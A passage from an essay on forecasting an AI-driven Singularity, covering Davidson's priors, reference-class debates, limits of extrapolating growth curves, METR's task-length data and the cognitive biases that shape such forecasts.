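Each date has some justification. Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. But the last column gives a year in 5000 BCE the same weight as a year of modern research. Davidson tried weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 was equivalent to only 139 to 220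 modern years. With N = 300, this weighting brings the forecast back up to about 3%.

The choice of what counts as a trial matters more. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the number of American researchers in all fields had grown by 4.3%, so trials were happening unusually fast in AI. This raised his central forecast from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted 1% increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, the forecast rose to 15%, partly because he gave more weight to a late starting date. He then combined the three units, with some weight on general AI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His cautious inputs gave 1% and 5%, and his aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%.

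Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published a visual guide to this model in 2022. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and no sensible probability, and called the method useless. The model does make the strange assumption that researchers could have built general AI in 1957, and that they were more likely to succeed then than in any later year. Davidson tested a version in which general AI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. With the chance of success in the first hundred years unchanged, the 2036 forecast rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, because more of the probability fell in later decades. The forecast therefore depends little on taking the trials literally, but it still depends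 on a first-year chance that Davidson chose largely by judgement.

A more serious limitation is that the model doesn't use evidence about what AI systems can do. Until general AI exists, a year of astonishing progress counts the same as a year of none. If general AI doesn't exist by 2025, Davidson's central estimate of its chance of arriving by 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%, however capable AI systems have become. He intended the forecast as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence. The forecast also covers only general AI, while the Singularity requires an intelligence explosion as well. Someone who accepts his 20% chance of general AI by 2100, and gives even odds that an explosion would follow, would put the chance of the Singularity at 10%.

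### Inside and outside views

Davidson's isolated person takes what psychologists call the outside view, which means ignoring the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. The inside view starts from the details. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped write a school curriculum, his team expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that many similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

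In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether this lesson applies to the Singularity. Both expected AI to transform the world eventually. Hanson took the outside view and used the earlier shifts in growth as his reference class. He thought the next shift might make the economy double in weeks. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier shifts, so he expected many people and companies to share the gains. He distrusted arguments that AI was an exception, because people who ignore base rates nearly always have a reason for treating their case as one.

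Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left all the others behind. He accepted the outside view for questions such as when students will finish their theses, where the same causes operate each time. But he argued that human brains had hardly changed between the first farms and the first factories, whereas AI would change the intelligence that does the inventing. He thought that people who apply the outside view to something so new end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He preferred to study the causes and draw only rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

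Yudkowsky was right that a precedent is useful only if similar causes are at work. But his method makes errors hard to detect, because a causal story without numbers can fit almost any observation. Hanson's reference class at least produced a pattern that others could check. The outside view also does not always favour skeptics, since Hanson used it to argue that the economy could come to double in weeks, which would easily count as a Singularity.

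Either side can still choose the reference class that suits it. A skeptic cites failed prophecies, a believer cites the industrial revolution, and each accuses the other of choosing the answer in advance. Writers on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". People can reduce the problem by choosing their classes before calculating the results and by giving some weight to classes they dislike. Suppose a skeptic gives 90% weight to counting growth shifts by calendar year, which yields a 1.2% chance by 2100, and 10% to counting them by technological progress, which yields 44%. The combined estimate is about 5.5%. To stay near 1%, the skeptic would have to reject the second method almost completely.

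### Who has to prove what?

Skeptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad, who uses this principle to put the burden of proof on believers, defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. The principle then follows from Bayes' theorem. If a claim starts at 0.1%, the evidence has to favour it by about 1,000 to 1 to make it as likely as not. Several weaker observations can together provide evidence that strong.

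Under this definition, the principle cannot show that the Singularity is extraordinary. A claim can be strange or momentous without being improbable, so the skeptic still needs a reason for the low prior, usually drawn from a reference class. Thorstad's reason is that very fast growth would have to continue until machines exceeded humans by as much as humans exceed mice. In Fisher and Severini's account, believers must instead show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That is a heavy burden for Kurzweil, but someone who expects only an intelligence explosion does not need a single law covering all of history.

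Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that continued steady growth is an extraordinary claim too. If the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy has roughly 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support about three economies the size of today's. Growth at the present rate must therefore end within 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since the first farms.

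The world economy can't have grown by 2% a year for long. If it always had, its output in about 1477 would have been as small as Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE. This growth rate is an exception in human history, even though people alive today are used to it. A skeptic therefore can't treat it as the natural state of the world and ask only believers for evidence.

Karnofsky's argument is much less informative about this century. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be only 1.2%, and it could end in a slow levelling-off or a collapse instead of an acceleration. An explosion would also run into the limit, since at 30% growth a year the economy would reach the same impossible size in about 620 years. The argument still supports measuring history by technological progress instead of calendar years, because it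 shows how unusual the present period is.

Skeptics can still demand strong evidence for a Singularity by a particular date, since the end of steady growth does not imply an explosion. Believers can still reject near-certainty that there will be no Singularity, because growth has already shifted twice and ambitious research often succeeds. None of these classes of past events gives a Singularity this century a better than even chance. Anyone who puts the chance that high needs evidence about AI itself, and a skeptic who puts it well below 1% needs to identify an obstacle that would prevent a Singularity.

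## What a growth curve can and cannot show about its future

The best-known evidence about AI itself is a set of steeply rising curves. Believers expect the steep rise to continue, skeptics expect the curves to flatten, and both predictions can usually fit the data so far. Early in a curve, ordinary measurement error can hide the difference between exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth.

### How long the curves stay together

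In the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If that share is x, then

level = original exponential × (1 − x)

where the original exponential is the one the curve followed when it was far below its ceiling. An S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling is therefore only 10% below that exponential. The last column of the table shows how soon the curve will reach half its ceiling, counted in the doubling times of its early growth.

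| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the original exponential | Early doubling times left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose a quantity initially doubles every year and each measurement is typically off by 20%. At a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity would be 10% below the original exponential, a shortfall too small to distinguish from measurement error. By the time the shortfall was as large as the error, the curve would be two years from its halfway point. In practice people would notice even later, because they have to estimate the exponential from the same data, and the slowdown lowers the fitted growth rate, which hides part of the shortfall.

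A curve that still looks exponential shows that the ceiling is not very close. If researchers could have detected a 20% shortfall from exponential growth and found none, the ceiling must be at least five times the present level. That guarantees only a little more than two further doublings, and the same data would fit a ceiling a million times higher equally well.

An explosion is also hard to detect in advance. In the feedback equation with r = 2, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the level becomes infinite after about 41 months. If the level starts at 1, it is 1/(1 − t/41)² after t months. The table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 12 months.

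| Months elapsed | Explosive curve | Exponential | Ratio | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 20.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 20.5 |
| 28 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 36 | 68 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5 |

The explosive curve reaches infinity at month 41. Halfway there, it has grown fourfold and the exponential curve about 3.3-fold, a gap of about 22%. If the measure can be wrong by a factor of two, a single reading can't distinguish the curves until month 28, when 13 months remain. By month 36 the difference would be obvious, but only five months would be left to act.

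Growth rates give an earlier signal. At the halfway point, the explosive curve's next doubling takes six months, while the exponential's takes twelve. But calculating a growth rate requires two readings, and their errors combine. If each reading is typically off by 20%, a true six-month growth factor of 2 could easily be measured as anything from 1.5 to 2.6, and the exponential's 1.4 as anything from 1.1 to 1.9. Researchers can narrow these ranges by averaging over many AI systems, provided the measurements don't all share the same fault.

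Even a perfectly measured drop in doubling time would not settle whether growth will keep accelerating. A company that automated part of its research once, and then gained nothing more, would also have a shorter doubling time for a while.

### What local measurements leave open

Ord showed that this difficulty does not come only from noise. He let A, the capability of AI, grow at a rate that depends on its current level in any way at all, so that dA/dt = f(A), and assumed only that the rate stays positive. The time A needs to climb from its starting level A₀ to infinity is then

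t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

This sum is the total time needed for every small step of the climb. If it is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a definite date. Any limited stretch of the climb takes a limited amount of time, so whether the total is finite depends on the steps that nobody has yet observed.

Suppose one technology's doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, with each taking about 71% as long as the last. Another's take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, so that the nth doubling takes 12/n months. The second looks more explosive, and it stays ahead through the sixteenth doubling, when it has grown about 65,000-fold. But if both patterns continue, only the first technology reaches infinity in a finite time, because its doubling times add up to about 41 months while the sum of the second's grows without limit.

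The second pattern matches one of Ord's examples, f(A) = A log(A), which produces doubly exponential growth. He also considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, even though economists' usual equation would suggest that its growth is hyperbolic.

A steady record is equally inconclusive. If ten doublings took 12 months each and every later one took 71% as long as the one before, growth would reach infinity about 149 months after the start, even though the first ten years gave no sign of it.

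The result is even stricter when improvement comes in separate rounds. Ord proved that growth is then singular only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days by the fourth round, but capability is still finite on every future date. A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that growth is singular, and Ord thinks researchers should track the length of the rounds separately.

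Ord accepts that local measurements can provide some evidence. One useful quantity is the elasticity of f, the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. A value above 1 over the observed range counts somewhat in favour of an explosion, and a value below 1 counts somewhat against it. The trend matters too. A value of 1.4 that has fallen from 1.8 over two years is weaker evidence for an explosion than a steady 1.4. Researchers can also ask how quickly, and how far, developers could shorten each round of improvement, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long theirs take. But close to the threshold, small differences decide the outcome and the available measurements are rough, so an elasticity of 1.05, give or take 0.2, is almost worthless as a forecast.

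Someone who assumes the feedback equation with a fixed r can still draw a firm conclusion from local data, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. Ord's result undermines confidence about whether growth becomes infinite, which believers don't need. Recent returns are still a reasonable guide to the next doubling or two, though not to the next ten.

### A curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

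The best-documented test of such a curve concerns people instead of machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began from the usual S-curve of animal populations, in which crowding makes each member's life harder and slows growth. They suspected that humans were different. Because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster for it. Fitting this idea to their 24 estimates of world population gave

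population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years left run until late 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles each time the remaining period halves.

The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve over nearly two thousand years, and the uncertainty in the final date was only 5.5 years either way. The forecast also seemed to become more accurate as evidence accumulated. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

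The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, 5.5 billion for 1993, 10.9 billion for 2010 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the actual population when the date arrived at around 8.3 billion. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, a number the formula had passed by 2009.

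The population growth rate began to decline long before population fell behind von Foerster's formula. In UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, only a few years after the forecast. Yet the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994. IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than many demographers' projections. So the formula forecast best after the trend behind it had begun to reverse, and two or three decades of good forecasts did not show that the mechanism was still working.

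Origo attributes the failure to a misunderstanding of why the population had grown. Better medicine, hygiene and food production had allowed more children to survive, but people had not decided to have more of them. As survival improved, and as cities and contraception spread, families became smaller. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this break in the loop between population and technology a cancelled singularity, and suggests that AI might restore the loop.

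Von Foerster and colleagues made the date conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. They hoped it would not, and called for society to cut the birth rate by about half, which is roughly what happened. The weak point was their margin of 5.5 years, which covered only the scatter of the data around the curve and left out the chance that people would start behaving differently. When they ran the formula backward, it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. That result was a warning that a curve that closely fits two thousand years of data may still be wrong outside that period.

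This is a single case, and people remember it because the forecast failed so badly. It is still a fair test of the method, since the data covered a long period, the fit was close and there was a plausible cause behind the formula. Family size would have been a better early check on the forecast than total population, where the change took longer to appear.

### METR's task-length series

The AI curve that people argue about most comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that progress is slowing, speeding up, or confirming what they already thought.

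METR combined three sets of tasks to produce a single series from 2019 onward. The tasks range from software chores that take a person seconds to research problems that take an expert a working day. METR times people on each task, has each AI attempt it several times, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. The AI's horizon is the human time at which its success rate falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded results: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

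These figures look like exponential growth, but the rate depends on the year the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists doubling times of about 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table below extrapolates at each rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month reached | Working year reached |
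|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the last date by more than two years. Later starts give faster growth, which could mean that progress is accelerating toward explosive growth. It could also mean that the trend changed once, to a new and steadier exponential, or that a burst of progress happened to fall in the most recent window. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and new techniques often bring quick gains at first.

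Some of the change may come from the measuring scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task becomes harder for an AI by the same amount each time the human time it takes doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For 29% of the tasks, METR also had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

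The models of 2023 and 2024 crossed that flat stretch, so their progress probably looks faster than it was. The horizon later doubled about every 102 days, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the flat stretch does not explain that speed because this whole range lies above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their method does not use release dates.

### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

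Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the METR data support levelling off just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which absolute growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

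That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because squared errors in hours depend almost entirely on the few longest horizons. Mistaking a 2-hour horizon for a 4-hour one counts 3,600 times as much as mistaking 2 minutes for 4. METR fitted its exponential by minimising proportional errors, which give all the models similar weight, so the curve was bound to do badly when judged by squared errors in hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable. They said that the data alone could not rule out either view, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rival forecast.

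Ge and colleagues' S-curve does imply a forecast, however. A symmetrical S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling could hardly have been much above 6 hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and the simple S-curve failed almost at once, because Opus 4.6 appeared that same month with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

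They also proposed that a language model's overall ability is roughly the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can grow exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. After that date, reasoning would at most double, and basic ability would grow only a little more.

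The idea is reasonable and resembles Kurzweil's succession of computing technologies. But a further breakthrough can always add another S-curve, so the general model fits continued exponential growth as easily as a plateau. It yields a testable forecast only when combined with the claim that no new breakthrough will arrive before a certain date. Ge and colleagues are right that past breakthroughs don't guarantee future ones, but their data don't show when the next will come.

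### Running out of hard tasks

A test can also create a bend in the curve or hide one. Scores on an ordinary exam have to level off near 100%, so they will form an S-curve even if the AI improves without limit. A time horizon has no such maximum, but METR can measure it only with tasks that the best models often fail. Ord notes that none of the tasks used for the series takes a human more than 16 hours.

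Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66, and that METR's staff warned how noisy the measurement was. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. The doubling time since o1 was about 147 days if the true horizon was 5 hours, and about 64 days if it was 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

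*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two faster rates in the January table.

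These results count against an early plateau and against Ge and colleagues' two-part model, which allows little more than one doubling after June 2026. At the reported pace, the horizon will have doubled twice by mid-January 2027. The results are much weaker evidence on whether growth is a steady exponential or an explosion, because a doubling time of 110 days is well within the earlier range of uncertainty. The choice of models on the chart can matter as much as the curve fitted to them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that, on a different index of capability, the public models could show a single jump, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models reveals an acceleration.

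### What a longer horizon would mean

Ord points out that even if METR had an endless supply of tasks and the horizon shot up to infinity, this could happen without a Singularity. The horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

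Those tasks are tidier than most work. On METR's own 16-point scale of messiness, described in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers make the chart almost no use for judging whether AI can replace human workers. This is too sweeping, because a consistent test can reveal large changes in ability even when its units are hard to interpret. But Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to assume that "a working week" means any week of any job.

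The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. If an intelligence explosion depends on choosing the right experiment as well as carrying it out, the length of tasks AI can complete could keep doubling every few months while people still set the pace of research.

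## Why both kinds of argument feel compelling

Even a careful reader can easily come to expect a Singularity after studying METR's chart, then doubt it after reading about slow experiments and human bottlenecks. Each argument is detailed where the other is vague, so someone who has just finished one understands its reasons but has little sense of what might outweigh them.

### Known obstacles and unknown inventions

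An extrapolation argument is specific about the past because it rests on a series of dated measurements. But the person making it can't name the inventions that will continue the trend, since describing an invention well enough to build it would mean having already invented it. A skeptic who points to a bottleneck can say exactly which input is scarce today and why the known substitutes fail, but can't show that nobody will find one that works.

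Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* criticizes believers in the Singularity for relying on an unspecified technological leap, and finds the same vagueness in Vinge's novella *True Names*. The novella spends pages on the battle against a self-aware program but only a few paragraphs on the program's origin. The program grew by itself from a scrap of code that a government project had left behind.

The same 2014 article also contains a good example of the skeptics' vagueness. Naam observed that AI was not heading towards general intelligence, since the program that beat the world chess champion could do nothing else and engineers were only building better specialised systems. Naam described the obstacle fairly for the time, but gave no hint of how people would get past it. Within about ten years, companies had used enormous amounts of text to train single models that could hold a conversation,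 write programs and solve mathematical problems.

Naam and George Dvorsky, a futurist who expected machine superintelligence, argued about the article soon afterwards in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam pointed to problems where exponentially more computing power brings only linear progress. Dvorsky replied that running many processors in parallel could make up for any shortage of power. They switched roles on the dangers of AI. Dvorsky raised the obstacles, arguing that a superintelligent AI could hack firewalls and antivirus programs, while Naam trusted that the technology behind a risk would also help people withstand it. Naam was also optimistic that exponential progress in solar power would continue. The same person can therefore find extrapolation convincing on one subject and bottlenecks convincing on another.

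The detailed part of each argument is usually weaker evidence than it seems. Engineers in almost any advancing field can name a problem they don't know how to solve. Suppose they can do so in 95% of the fields where progress will continue for another decade, and in all the fields where it will stop. Naming such a problem then raises the odds that progress will stop by only about 5%. An unbroken trend is also weak evidence that progress will continue, since the early part of an S-curve looks the same. Better evidence would concern the vague part of each argument, such as how often people have overcome obstacles of the same kind, or whether the process that produced the earlier inventions is still working.

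### How people misjudge compound growth

Believers often suspect that skeptics don't grasp exponential growth, and psychologists have good evidence that many people don't. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the values of a rapidly growing pollution index and asked them to predict its value for 1979. Ninety percent predicted less than half the value given by the formula behind the series.

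*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people continued exponential series at a steady growth rate, but usually used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would treat a yearly doubling as growth of 15% a year. They would expect a fourfold increase over ten years, while the series would actually grow 1,024-fold.

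However, the correct answer in the pollution experiment assumed that the formula would continue to hold, so people who expected pollution to level off had a sensible reason to give a lower number. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) avoids this problem by studying loans and investments, where growth compounds by known rules. It found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences.

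In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, although it had already happened. The error is also common among people other than the students who usually volunteer for laboratory studies. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* classed about a third of a sample representative of the United States as fully biased, and a simple graph did not help them.

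Logarithmic axes, where each equal step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same amount, can help people judge exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They badly underestimated growth on ordinary axes but were close to correct on logarithmic ones. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic axes, which turn exponential growth into a straight line. This helps readers extend the trend correctly, but it doesn't show whether the growth will continue.

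The bias can also make people too confident in a trend. Suppose AI progress requires companies to double their spending every year, starting from $1 billion. After ten years they would need to spend about $1 trillion a year. Someone who makes the typical mistake would expect about $4 billion and conclude that companies could easily afford it. Misjudging exponential growth therefore makes some people expect too little of AI and others overlook how quickly its costs would grow.

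### What detail does to a probability

People tend to find an event more likely when someone describes it in more detail. In one experiment, people judged that 58% of American deaths have natural causes. Others judged cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and their answers of 18%, 22% and 33% added up to 73%. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like this in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. In their model,

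judged probability = support for the claim ÷ (support for the claim + support for the alternative)

where support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Say, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a support of 1 for a Singularity and 3 against it, which gives a probability of 25%. If a believer describes several routes to it and the support for it doubles, the probability rises to 40%. If a skeptic describes several obstacles instead and doubles the support against it, the probability falls to 14%. If both do so, it returns to 25%.

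Experts make the same mistake in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half saw a list that named three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover exactly the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

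In another test, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages should have added up to 100%, but came to 164%. To check whether people overrate whatever they have to judge, the researchers asked medical students about the same patient, but gave them only two possibilities, survival and death in hospital. Those averages added up to 99%, so the extra probability appeared only when a question named one possibility and left several others unnamed.

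People who make a bottleneck argument name the obstacle but group the possible solutions under a heading like "some future breakthrough", while those who support an extrapolation with a detailed account of the feedback loop group the possible obstacles under "unforeseen problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people allow for possibilities that are not listed separately, using a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When three of the main branches were removed, experienced mechanics should have assigned all the missing cases to "all other problems", but they assigned only about half, and people who were not mechanics did much worse.

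A plausible cause can also make an event seem more likely, even when it makes the claim more specific and therefore less probable. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank, by likelihood, what a police investigation into a businessman might find. One group read that he had killed an employee, and another that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23% ranked the murder as more likely than drug addiction. In the second, 50% did, even though the first version covers that motive and every other. Believers in the singularity offer a cause of this kind when they describe a machine that designs better machines, and skeptics do when they point to a shortage of computing power.

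Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined an outcome and then became more confident in it. Koehler argued that this happens because people temporarily assume the outcome is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. The assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret what they have, and some of this effect remains after they stop making it. This describes well what happens to someone who reads a believer's essay and then a skeptic's. Tešić and Hahn add that people are more inclined to believe simple explanations, and the feedback loop and the weakest link are both very simple.

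The reasons given for a probability can change how people interpret it, even when the number stays the same. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, had people read a doctor's estimate for a surgical operation. Those who read it with favourable reasons were more optimistic than those who read the same estimate with unfavourable ones. A believer and a skeptic could therefore both give a 10% chance of a Singularity and, by offering different reasons, leave their audiences with different impressions.

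We can't learn from these experiments whether a Singularity is likely. Most of them show that two answers are inconsistent, but not which is closer to the truth. If reading a detailed scenario raises someone's estimate from 5% to 15% without providing any new information, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but it could be either. The heart attack case is an exception because medical records give the real frequencies, which show that every group's estimate was too high.

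Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A reader who has just studied a bottleneck could spend as long listing specific ways around it, and one who has studied a growth curve could list specific things that might end it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the reader still has to judge how good each item is. Some older disputes whose outcomes are now known suggest what to look for.

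### Two obstacles that people overcame

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating nations would soon run short of food. He calculated that new farmland could keep up with their growing populations only until about 1931. After that, farmers would need nitrogen fertiliser to raise yields, and its main source was a limited deposit of nitrate in Chile.

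Crookes was right about the obstacle. He also told his audience that chemists could remove it, because nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air and an electric arc can make it combine with oxygen. Within ten years, a Norwegian company was selling fertiliser made this way. But the process used a great deal of electricity, and it was replaced by a different one. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and the German company BASF opened a factory in 1913.

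A well-informed person in 1898 could have known that the raw material was practically unlimited, that the necessary reaction was possible, and that anyone who made it cheap would become rich, even though nobody could yet have described Haber's process. The uncertainty was about how much the reaction would cost and when it would be ready, and by Crookes's estimate chemists had about thirty years.

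Moore's law faced a longer series of obstacles. In the early 1980s many engineers expected that light would be unable to print chip features smaller than about one micrometre, because that is close to the light's wavelength. IBM and others spent heavily on X-rays as a replacement. But engineers switched to shorter wavelengths of light and improved the lenses and masks, and by the late 1990s they were printing features of a quarter of a micrometre. Later warnings were also premature, although the industry needed ever more researchers to prove them wrong.

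People in the 1980s could have known that one micrometre was a limit of particular equipment and that atoms were thousands of times smaller. They also knew that several groups of engineers were working on different solutions, each with a large market waiting. Some warnings were correct, though. Engineers had long worried about heat, and in the mid-2000s it largely stopped the rise in processors' clock speeds, while the number of transistors kept growing. Almost the same reasoning could have led a skeptic to predict correctly that clock speeds would stop rising and incorrectly that Moore's law would end.

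### Two trends that stopped

The Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 300 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. At that rate, passengers would have travelled at 2,700 km/h by 1980 and 8,100 by 2002. The trend seemed to continue when Concorde began carrying passengers at about 2,200 km/h in 1976. Boeing had designed its 747 so that airlines could easily turn it into a freighter once supersonic aircraft took over the passenger routes. But airlines flew only fourteen Concordes and retired the last in 2003, and today's airliners are about as fast as the 707.

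The trend stopped at 900 km/h because each further gain cost more and was worth less to passengers, not because of a law of physics. People could have calculated both effects in the 1960s. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so a supersonic airliner burns several times as much fuel per passenger. On a flight of 5,600 km, roughly the distance from London to New York, going from 300 to 900 km/h saves more than twelve hours. Tripling the speed again saves about four hours, and a third tripling saves less than an hour and a half. The strength of public opposition to sonic booms was harder to foresee, and it led the United States to ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973.

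In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". During the 1960s the prices of American nuclear plants seemed to support his prediction, and in the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 reactors by the end of the century. But construction costs rose, and in 2000 the country had about a tenth of that number.

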